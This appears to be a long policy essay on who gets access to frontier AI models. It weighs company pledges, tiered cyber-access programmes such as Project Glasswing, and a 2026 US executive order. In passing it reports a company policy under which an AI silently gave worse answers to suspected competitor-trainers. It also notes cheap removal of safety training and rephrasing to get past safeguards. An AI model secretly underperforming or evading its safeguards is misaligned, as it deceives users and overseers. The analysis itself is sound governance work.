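If a developer had to give everyone its best model, legislators would have less need to ask how its internal model differs from the public one. Some companies talk as if they intend to provide such access. *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki, lists giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among the company's goals (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposed "delivering superintelligence to everyone", where superintelligence means AI beyond human capacity. How much an opposition party or a newspaper could demand based on such statements depends on what "for everyone" means.

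### Four meanings of "for everyone"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguished four things that AI companies might mean when they spoke of democratising AI:

- Use: more people can use AI products.
- Development: more people can build or adapt AI systems.
- Profits: more people share in the money that AI earns.
- Governance: more people have a say in decisions about AI.

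Sam Altman once wrote that he wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance all to be "widely and fairly shared". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was talking about wealth when he said the benefits should go to "all of humanity, ideally".

A company can keep its promise of AI for everyone by sharing a system's benefits, yet break it by restricting who can use the system. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to design toxins. Few people would gain much from using it themselves, so a designated user could run it and everyone could have the medicines. That may be the best arrangement for medicine, but it does not work as a check on power, because an opposition party cannot rely on the government to find the loopholes that the government plans to use.

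Seger and colleagues argue that wider use of AI is good only if the people it affects want it, and that a public might sensibly choose to restrict a dangerous model, as it restricts some medicines. They would call availability alone "broad accessibility" and reserve "democratisation" for shared decisions. This is a helpful correction to company language, but a legislative majority trying to entrench itself could vote to restrict its opponents' AI. Seger and colleagues count constitutional protection for minorities among democratic methods, and an opposition's right to AI would need that kind of protection.

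### OpenAI's mission and later promises

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. This is mainly a promise to share the benefits of AGI, so OpenAI could keep its best model to itself, use it to develop cheap medicines for every country, and reasonably claim to have fulfilled its mission. It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

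In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". On a fair reading, this means OpenAI should refuse to help a president take over an election commission. Refusing would restrain the president but give the opposition nothing, and OpenAI would decide for itself what counted as "unduly".

The company's earlier wording was more demanding. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Under that wording, someone could have objected that one group was getting much more than another, but the current mission doesn't include evenness.

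In April 2026 OpenAI came closer to promising access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI. But he added that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", so it could restrict what users can do while society prepares for a risk. The Decoder reads this as reserving the right to change course. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI changes its principles, and journalists could at least check whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

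In the plan they published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki write that they believe AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They give no date for providing everyone with a personal AGI, and they do not say whether it will be the same model that does the research. If it is a weaker one, OpenAI could meet both goals while the public fell further behind the company.

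OpenAI has said the most about governance. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a US federal law under which elected governments, rather than companies acting alone, would set the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would test the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

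CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint, Khan (2026) concludes that the "mandatory" test is closer to advice and would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan accepts that this design keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. That matters a great deal to anyone who fears a president would use the power to block releases against opponents.

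Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Khan reports that it would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail a test. This would give the public more protection from dangerous models, but it would not help a newspaper get a model that the company has decided to keep for itself.

The blueprint could do more about access lag. OpenAI wants independent experts to periodically assess highly capable models in internal use and report to CAISI. But CAISI belongs to the executive branch, so the president's officials could learn what those models can do before the opposition does, unless Congress required CAISI to share the findings. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working tests, laws such as California's SB 53 would lapse with nothing ready to replace them.

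### Meta's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, and that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. This is the simplest form of the argument for comparable access, and it works only if the lawyers are about equally good.

Meta's plan might still leave people with unequal access. The company would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, which Zuckerberg says would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. But an auction gives capacity to whoever will pay most for it. Suppose a tenant and a property company both use Meta's model in a court case against each other. The tenant's free version might work on the case for ten minutes, while the company buys a thousand hours. If demand tripled the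 price, a small party with a fixed budget would get a third of the work it had planned on.

Zuckerberg also proposes that frontier labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the model. He expects police and other defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes more advanced models. That is reasonable for fighting crime, but he also lists government tyranny among the risks of AI, and a government that gets a model early to protect the power grid would also have it before the political opposition.

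Zuckerberg promises that personal agents will have privacy options strong enough that nobody else can see a user's information, much as encryption works on WhatsApp. This would help a political party that worries about who reads its queries. Yet he also wants labs to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems, which is hard if nobody can see what users do. His essay leaves open how the free versions would pay for themselves. PPC Land points out that it never mentions advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter.

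Meta has been more cautious about letting others build on its models. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg said the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### The Open Weights letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories include Google, Meta, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI, which signed after the letter's first release, but not Anthropic. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says that Microsoft shepherded the letter and sees it as an attempt to counter any move by the US government to ban or limit open-weight models.

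The letter is mostly about the ability to build with AI. Its signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can adapt an open-weight model without training their own, and can avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that releasing weights is risky because nobody can take them back, but no signatory commits to publishing a model. They ask policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

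They come close to asking for comparable access when they write that defenders against cyberattacks need "models with comparable capabilities", but they mean comparable to the attackers' models, not to those of developers or rulers. For everyday work they recommend cheaper, specialised models and reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". That is good advice for a factory, but a parliament may not discover that a problem needed a frontier model until the government has used one against it.

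### Holding a company to its word

Anyone who wanted to hold a company to one of these statements would need to know which model it covers, how soon people will get it, when the company may withdraw it, and who could complain. Few of the statements are that specific:

| Statement | Sense of "for everyone" | Which model | How soon | Withdrawal | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Share of the gains | None named | No date | Not covered | The nonprofit that oversees the company; attorneys general |
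| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Use; share of the gains | "A personal AGI" | No date | Not covered | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Say in decisions | The most capable, for testing only | Testing before release | Developer decides on release | Regulators, if Congress writes penalties |
| Meta's offer of free versions, August 2026 | Use | Not specified | No date | Not covered | Nobody named |
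| The open letter led by Microsoft, July 2026 | Ability to build | Any that a developer publishes | When the developer chooses | Impossible after download | Nobody, since no one promises a model |

OpenAI's mission has the most oversight. Since a restructuring completed in October 2025, the company's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors and can remove them. Not For Private Gain (2026), which scrutinises the restructuring, said in September 2026 that OpenAI would soon have to publish its first report under the new arrangement, and set out what the public and the attorneys general would need from it. The nonprofit could replace directors who neglected the mission, but a newspaper that had lost its account would still have to persuade the nonprofit that this breached the mission.

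Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune, expects it to be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety, because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety. The same reasoning applies to access, which a mission to benefit humanity doesn't mention either.

Companies can make more exact promises. Seger and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they exceeded a threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. An outsider could tell when the duty began and whether the company had paid, which is impossible with an undated promise of personal AGI.

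### Why 1.2 billion users do not amount to parity

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. If "for everyone" means use of a product, the company has gone a long way towards keeping its promise. But in the same month it limited the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, so almost all of those users cannot use the full capabilities of its best model.

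The number of users would be a poor guide to parity even if OpenAI restricted nothing. If each of 1.2 billion users got half an hour of a model's work a week, together they would receive 600 million hours. That is about 120 times what 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported on its main internal platform in August, could do in a week if they worked around the clock. But the public's hours would be divided among all those users and spent on homework, recipes and job applications, while one management can direct all 30,000 agents towards a single goal. If 10,000 volunteers gave their whole weekly allowance to an opposition party, the party would have 5,000 hours, about a thousandth of what those agents could do in a week.

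### Products or mandates

The companies can reply that they reached a billion people without any legal duty to do so, and that selling more AI will spread power further. When OpenAI explained why it wanted a new corporate structure, it said that serving all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. It admitted that it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use. A law that guaranteed access would not supply more chips, but investors who expect a profit might pay for them.

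The stronger argument in the letter is that open-weight models create competition among developers, chip makers and cloud providers, which lowers prices. Leading companies do seem to face competitive pressure. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", despite their many users. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can often go to another.

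Badly designed rules could weaken that competition. Khan says the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint could act as a tollbooth just as a startup tries to reach the frontier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones.

Critics answer that customers have access only as long as the owner allows it. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes that even users of open-weight models depend on concentrated markets for chips, led by Nvidia, and for cloud computing, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All four companies signed the letter. Von Thun suggests competition rules and interoperability requirements to make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, and warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

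Competition works well against a company that overcharges or turns away one customer. It works less well if every supplier withholds the same capability, whether for safety or because a government asked them to. It also does little for customers who bring in almost no revenue. An opposition party in a country of two million people may badly need a frontier model and still be too small for any company to make an exception for it. A mandate could cover that party, but in most countries the enforcer would be the government the party is trying to check.

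## The conflict with preventing misuse

If legislators required developers to give small opposition parties access to frontier models, they would have to decide which capabilities the parties could use, and some of the most useful ones are dangerous. Suppose a party suspects that the government has tampered with vote-counting software. To prove it, the party needs a model that can search the software for hidden flaws and show how someone could exploit them. A person who wanted to rig the count would ask for the same help.

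Forethought compares two dangers here. One is a coup, and the other is proliferation, meaning that terrorists or hostile states get hold of a dangerous capability. Both depend on who can use it:

- If nobody can use it, both dangers are small as long as the model's safeguards hold. If one person finds a way round them, that person becomes the only holder.
- If one person or a small group can use it, the risk of a coup is very high. Forethought strongly advises against this.
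- If several trusted parties can use it, they can check each other, and there are still few people who could misuse or leak it.
- If everyone can use it, nobody has exclusive access, but terrorists have it too.

Forethought thinks developers could make most capabilities public with negligible risk, so the conflict concerns only a minority of capabilities. It favours having several trusted holders for the dangerous ones, with more than one party monitoring what those holders do.

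### Different rules for different capabilities

Forethought's rules depend on how much harm a stranger could do with a capability and how much power one person would gain by keeping it:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee it | No private company does this research without government supervision |
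| Hacking and cyber defence | People who secure critical systems first, others later | Several parties monitor even defensive use |
| AI research | Employees in many teams, auditors and safety institutes | Logs of use, and more approvals for projects that need a lot of computing power |
| Strategy, persuasion and legal work | The public where possible; otherwise many independent trusted parties | Rules against misuse wherever access or computing power stays concentrated |

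The military rule lets a legislature oversee weapons without giving it access to the AI that designs them, so a committee would learn what the army was building but could not build it. Forethought applies the same rule to factories, because a plant that makes ordinary robots might switch quickly and quietly to making armed ones.

For hacking capabilities, Forethought's order of access starts with AI developers' systems, the military, and the organisations that oversee developers. Access would then widen, partly so that a small group does not keep the capability to itself. Political parties and newspapers are not on the early list, but they have a good claim to be, because a ruler with the best hacking tools would have an obvious reason to read the opposition's email. Parties have been hacked before, as when Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic National Committee's network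 in 2016.

AI research is difficult to regulate because good and bad uses look alike. An engineer who trains a model without safeguards may be building a private tool for the chief executive or testing how dangerous the model could become. Forethought suggests allowing such work, logging it, and later comparing it with the engineer's official duties.

These rules assume that a developer can offer some capabilities while withholding others. A frontier model that analyses budgets well may also be good at hacking, so a developer can share its budget skills widely only if safeguards reliably block the hacking. Developers can do this to a degree when the model runs on their own computers, but it is much harder when anyone can download and modify the model.

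### An illustration of how the two risks grow

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year. Suppose also that when someone tries to abuse power, each independent institution with the capability has a 30 percent chance of stopping them. With N holders:

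Chance of at least one misuse in a year = 1 − 0.999^N

Chance that every institution fails = 0.7^N

| Holders | At least one misuse in a year | Every institution fails to stop an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost zero |

Most of the protection comes from the first few independent holders. Moving from one holder to ten cuts the chance that every institution fails by 67 percentage points and adds less than one point of misuse risk. Moving from ten to 1,000 can lower the chance of failure by at most three more points, and it makes misuse more likely than not.

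The best number of holders also depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone attempts a power grab. If a successful one would do as much harm as a case of misuse, expected harm is lowest with four holders. If it would do ten times as much harm, the best number is ten, and if it would do a hundred times as much, the best number is 17. So under these assumptions, even people who fear a power grab far more than misuse should want a few dozen holders at most.

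### Why the real numbers could be very different

The calculation assumes that institutions fail independently, but a would-be autocrat tries to make them fail together. He might replace the judges and the election commissioners in the same month, or pressure the one company that supplies them all with AI. If there is a 20 percent chance that such a move disables every institution at once, the chance that they all fail is 33 percent with five institutions and 22 percent with ten, and it never drops below 20 percent, however many have access. Giving access to an eleventh domestic agency would barely reduce the risk, but giving it to a foreign newspaper that uses a different supplier might reduce it a lot.

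Misuse can also spread from one holder to many. A method of bypassing the safeguards on a shared model may work for every user. A thief who copies the weights from one careless holder can pass them to any number of people, and the number of authorised holders is then a poor guide to how many people have the model.

Holders also differ in how well they can check a president. A constitutional court can void his decree, but a bank that uses AI to repair its own software does little to stop him and still adds slightly to the risk of misuse. A country might therefore have hundreds of companies with access to hacking tools and still have too few institutions that could use them against an abuse of power. If vetting cut each holder's yearly chance of misuse to 0.01 percent, 1,000 holders would carry a combined yearly risk of about 10 percent instead of 63 percent.

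Nobody has measured how likely an institution is to stop an abuse or how likely a holder is to misuse the capability, and the best number of holders depends heavily on both. If each institution had only a 5 percent chance of stopping an abuse, the chance that all of them failed would be 60 percent with ten institutions and 8 percent with fifty, which favors sharing much more widely. If each holder had a 1 percent chance of misusing the capability in a year, the chance that at least one of ten holders did so would be nearly 10 percent.

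Finally, giving more people or organizations access to a model can make misuse less harmful. If enough software companies use a hacking model to repair their products, a criminal who gets the same model later will find fewer flaws to exploit. The largest experiment so far in sharing a dangerous capability with selected users was based on this reasoning.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

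Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also admitted.

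These criteria make sense for preventing a disaster, but they would leave out most counterweights. Newspapers and opposition parties would not qualify, because hacking one would not cut off the water supply to 100 million people. Organisations also had to persuade one company, Anthropic, to admit them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months lobbying it behind the scenes.

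Anthropic thought the group was much too small. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. But it said it did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without such safeguards.

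### Three levels of trust

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its less powerful models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three levels of the new programme. Anthropic tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated cyber operations, each attempted five times:

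| Level | Who can apply | What they may do | Simulated operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | No application needed | Review code and find flaws in their own source code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, software maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm flaws | 4 of 50 |
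| Red Team | Organisations only, including government teams | Carry out authorised simulated attacks as well | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same work on high-risk systems, with the fewest blocks | About 68% with no safeguards at all |

The last figure, from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), is almost the same as the Red Team result, so in this test the safeguards did very little once Anthropic had approved a user for simulated attacks. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but protection depends mainly on approving the right people. For ordinary users, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to share a model's other skills widely, but it is weaker evidence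 about determined attackers, who can rephrase a request until something gets through.

A parliament's security team could probably get Defense access to protect its own network. To test the government's vote-counting software, it would need Red Team access and the agreement of the ministry that runs the software, because users at that level may attack only systems they have authority to test. The ministry's own testers could apply for Red Team access, but an independent researcher working alone for the opposition could not. Requiring permission makes sense because it helps keep strangers from breaking into election systems. A court or an electoral commission could solve the problem if it had the power to authorise a test that the ministry opposed.

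Applicants also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data to watch for misuse. It plans to let eligible companies store the data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the programme is open only to paying customers. For the Specialized level, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

OpenAI's version is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February with automated identity checks, and OpenAI then added higher levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The two main tiers are now Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue, which is for defending their own systems. Red needs separate approval and includes models specialised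 for cybersecurity.

OpenAI decides whether to approve applicants by weighing their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity generally. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI checks that they use hardware security keys. A security researcher working alone can therefore qualify, which matters in a country where independent institutions are weak. But OpenAI has a lot of discretion in judging how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally, and a party that wanted to examine a single ministry's software might score poorly there.

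### Was the model dangerous enough to withhold?

Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate Mythos's cyber capabilities, because saying a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. The best independent check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw in software from building an exploit (a working method of attack that uses the flaw), both of which an attacker needs to do.

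The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the tests that sceptics had used to argue that the two models were equally good ran an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

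It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a breakthrough at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and unusually well checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves defenders' time.

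Overall, Epoch AI concluded that the danger was real. If everyone had such a model, software companies would probably have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. This supports temporarily withholding the ability to build exploits. It also suggests that the organisations Anthropic turned away lost less than it first seemed, because they could already search their own code with other models.

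A delay is useful only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime. According to Anthropic's survey, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches, compared with more than 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found. Only 33 organisations supplied data, so both totals are incomplete, but Anthropic says that confirming, reporting and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three cybersecurity organisations say that, in the near term, organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

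The same reasoning gives little support for withholding strategic or legal skills. A software company wants to fix its product before criminals get the model. But if a president's staff find a loophole that lets him replace the election commission, only lawmakers can close it, and his own party may hold the majority. Delaying the opposition's access would give the president more time to use the loophole without giving anyone else a reason to close it.

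### A public body that sets the tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which capabilities to restrict and whom to trust. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose moving those decisions to public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. They want access to become narrower as AI becomes more capable, more autonomous and more likely to cause serious harm, and they describe three tiers:

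- AI for Learning covers small models for students, teachers and the public. Anyone can use them anonymously, and developers can publish their weights.
- AI for Exploration covers stronger models for researchers and businesses. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for stronger models.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations get access, through a service that logs their use and can cut them off, and developers do not publish the weights.

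A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose together with its safety record. It goes in the highest tier it reaches on any of these four measures, so a developer cannot get a powerful model into the Learning tier by calling it a homework helper. A moderately capable model could also be placed in the frontier tier if it can work for long periods with authority to act on other systems.

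This rule is cautious and reasonable for dangerous systems, but it works badly for comparable access because it classifies whole systems. If a frontier model is excellent at both constitutional law and hacking, its hacking skill puts it in the top tier, so an opposition party would need vetting even to compare two versions of an election bill. Under Forethought's rules, the developer would share the legal skill and restrict the hacking. Anthropic's public models already work roughly this way.

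Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent checks them. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and tend to use crude thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, with an international organisation to publish common criteria. That would address part of the complaint about companies choosing their own partners, provided the evaluators were also independent of the government, which national safety institutes often are not.

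Their mathematical version has a more basic gap, because no term represents the danger that too few people have access. Toh and Jain write the breadth of access as a number X between 0 (nobody has access) and 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). X must stay below a ceiling that falls as capability, autonomy and stakes increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. This ceiling limits the risk from people who have the model. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They expect broad access to the middle tier, and frontier access for vetted researchers and auditors, to reduce this problem without removing it.

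A guarantee of access would add a minimum number of independent holders. In the earlier illustration, with a limit of 1 percent on misuse and 3 percent on the chance that every institution fails, about ten would be the only acceptable number. For a more dangerous capability, the minimum might exceed the maximum that the misuse limit allows. The only option left would then be for nobody to hold it, and Toh and Jain already want a limit on capability beyond which no one should build or deploy a system. Such a rule would prevent a power grab only if it also bound the head of state and the developer's own executives.

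### Companies as arbiters

Critics of restricted access mostly accept that some AI capabilities are dangerous, but they dispute who should decide on the restrictions. Konwinski worries that a company that controls access to the frontier starts to see itself as the technology's governor. He cites a 2026 Anthropic policy that let its AI silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company had assumed it was entitled to make that choice.

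The example also matters for opposition parties, because users cannot easily tell when a model has quietly become less helpful. A party that lost its account would at least know it needed another supplier.

Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, since medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. He does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with enough computing power and access to leading models for independent scientists to work at the frontier, though he admits that its budget could not match those of the largest companies. Such a commons would train people who could test a developer's claims about danger. A legislature would still need a separate right to use the models itself.

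In her Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Allison Stanger accepts that restricting Mythos Preview may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone, without public deliberation or accountability. She also doubts that companies can create their own overseers. Facebook set up an Oversight Board for content decisions and funded it with more than $200 million, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules without consulting the board.

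Anthropic would probably agree with some of this. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run such work. But it needed to decide in April, when no such body existed. Releasing the model to everyone would also have been a decision by one company, and a much harder one to undo.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that developers should be free to release powerful open-weight models unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Organizations other than AI developers can also prevent harm, including banks that block suspicious payments and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA. If open models always stay behind the frontier, businesses and public agencies will have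 to rent essential tools from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism".

The essay claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but its evidence is now out of date. Epoch AI has since found a large improvement in models' ability to build exploits, which meets the essay's demand for specific evidence, at least for hacking. No comparable result shows that broad access to AI for legal research or political strategy would cause a catastrophe, so the burden-of-proof argument remains much stronger for those uses.

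### What nobody can take back

Toh and Jain argue for withholding frontier weights mainly because a developer cannot monitor, repair or recall a model once others have downloaded it. Those who download it can remove the safeguards, combine the model with other tools and publish the result without the developer knowing.

A model's safeguards can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing power. A regulator who tests the original model therefore learns little about the modified versions that people will use. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through the developer's customisation service, but in that case the developer can notice and close the account.

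Supporters of restricted access can therefore argue that their mistakes are easier to fix. If Anthropic was too cautious in April, it could admit more partners in June, as it did, but it could not have undone a mistaken decision to publish the weights.

This is a good argument for waiting, but a power grab can be irreversible as well. If a ruler takes control of the courts and the election commission while only his side has a capability, giving it to the opposition a year later may change nothing. The strength of the argument depends on how likely each disaster is during the wait. For hacking tools that Anthropic expects other companies to match within a year, misuse seems the more immediate danger. The risk of a power grab would weigh more for a strategic planner that one developer shared only with the president.

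Restrictions also won't last forever. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by about half a year. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless, but they expect their scheme to make frontier models spread less often and at greater expense.

### Checking who the user is

Stanger's alternative to leaving decisions with companies would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and leave the rest open to everyone. She compares this to a driver's licence, which establishes a person's identity without requiring loyalty to anyone. An opposition politician could then qualify on the same terms as a minister, without needing a company or the government to approve of her plans.

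An identity check does less to prevent misuse than the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, where applicants must also say what they intend to do. It deters people who need to stay anonymous and helps the police find those who misuse their access. It does not stop a licensed engineer who decides to sell an exploit, and someone planning a mass killing may not care about being identified. For pathogens, Stanger's licence would probably also have to include monitoring and proof that the applicant needs access. For hacking tools, the licence alone might be enough at the lower levels, once companies have repaired the worst flaws.

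Proving one's identity is also riskier for some people than for others. If the interior ministry issued the licences, the government would know which journalists were using the strongest models and when they started. Stanger wants civil-society institutions, such as public libraries, to run AI services under their own rules. A library could check a reporter's identity without telling the ministry or the developer, though a court order might still force the library to reveal the name.

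## When a government decides who gets access: the United States in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic chose its own Glasswing partners. By July it had switched off its newest models for almost three weeks in response to a government directive, OpenAI had limited a launch at officials' request, and the press was reporting that the White House would approve partners from then on. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use AI to check a government, because the government now helps decide who gets access.

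### The June executive order

The White House became involved because of alarm about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government first access to new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

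In late May, the Trump administration abruptly postponed an executive order almost identical to the one Trump signed on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before anyone else outside the company got access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

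The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Officials build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
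4. The government and the developers work together to choose those partners.

The order limits the government's head start over the partners to 30 days, but it does not limit how long the public waits after that. Although the test covers only hacking, the government gets early access to all of a covered model's skills, including law and strategy. The order calls for a later framework to set rules on how officials may use a model during the early period. Those rules could forbid them to plan an election campaign with it.

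The order directs agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It does not mention Congress, the federal courts, political parties or the press. Under a clause common to such orders, it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a newspaper that failed to get a model could not use the order to claim access.

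### Nineteen days without Fable 5

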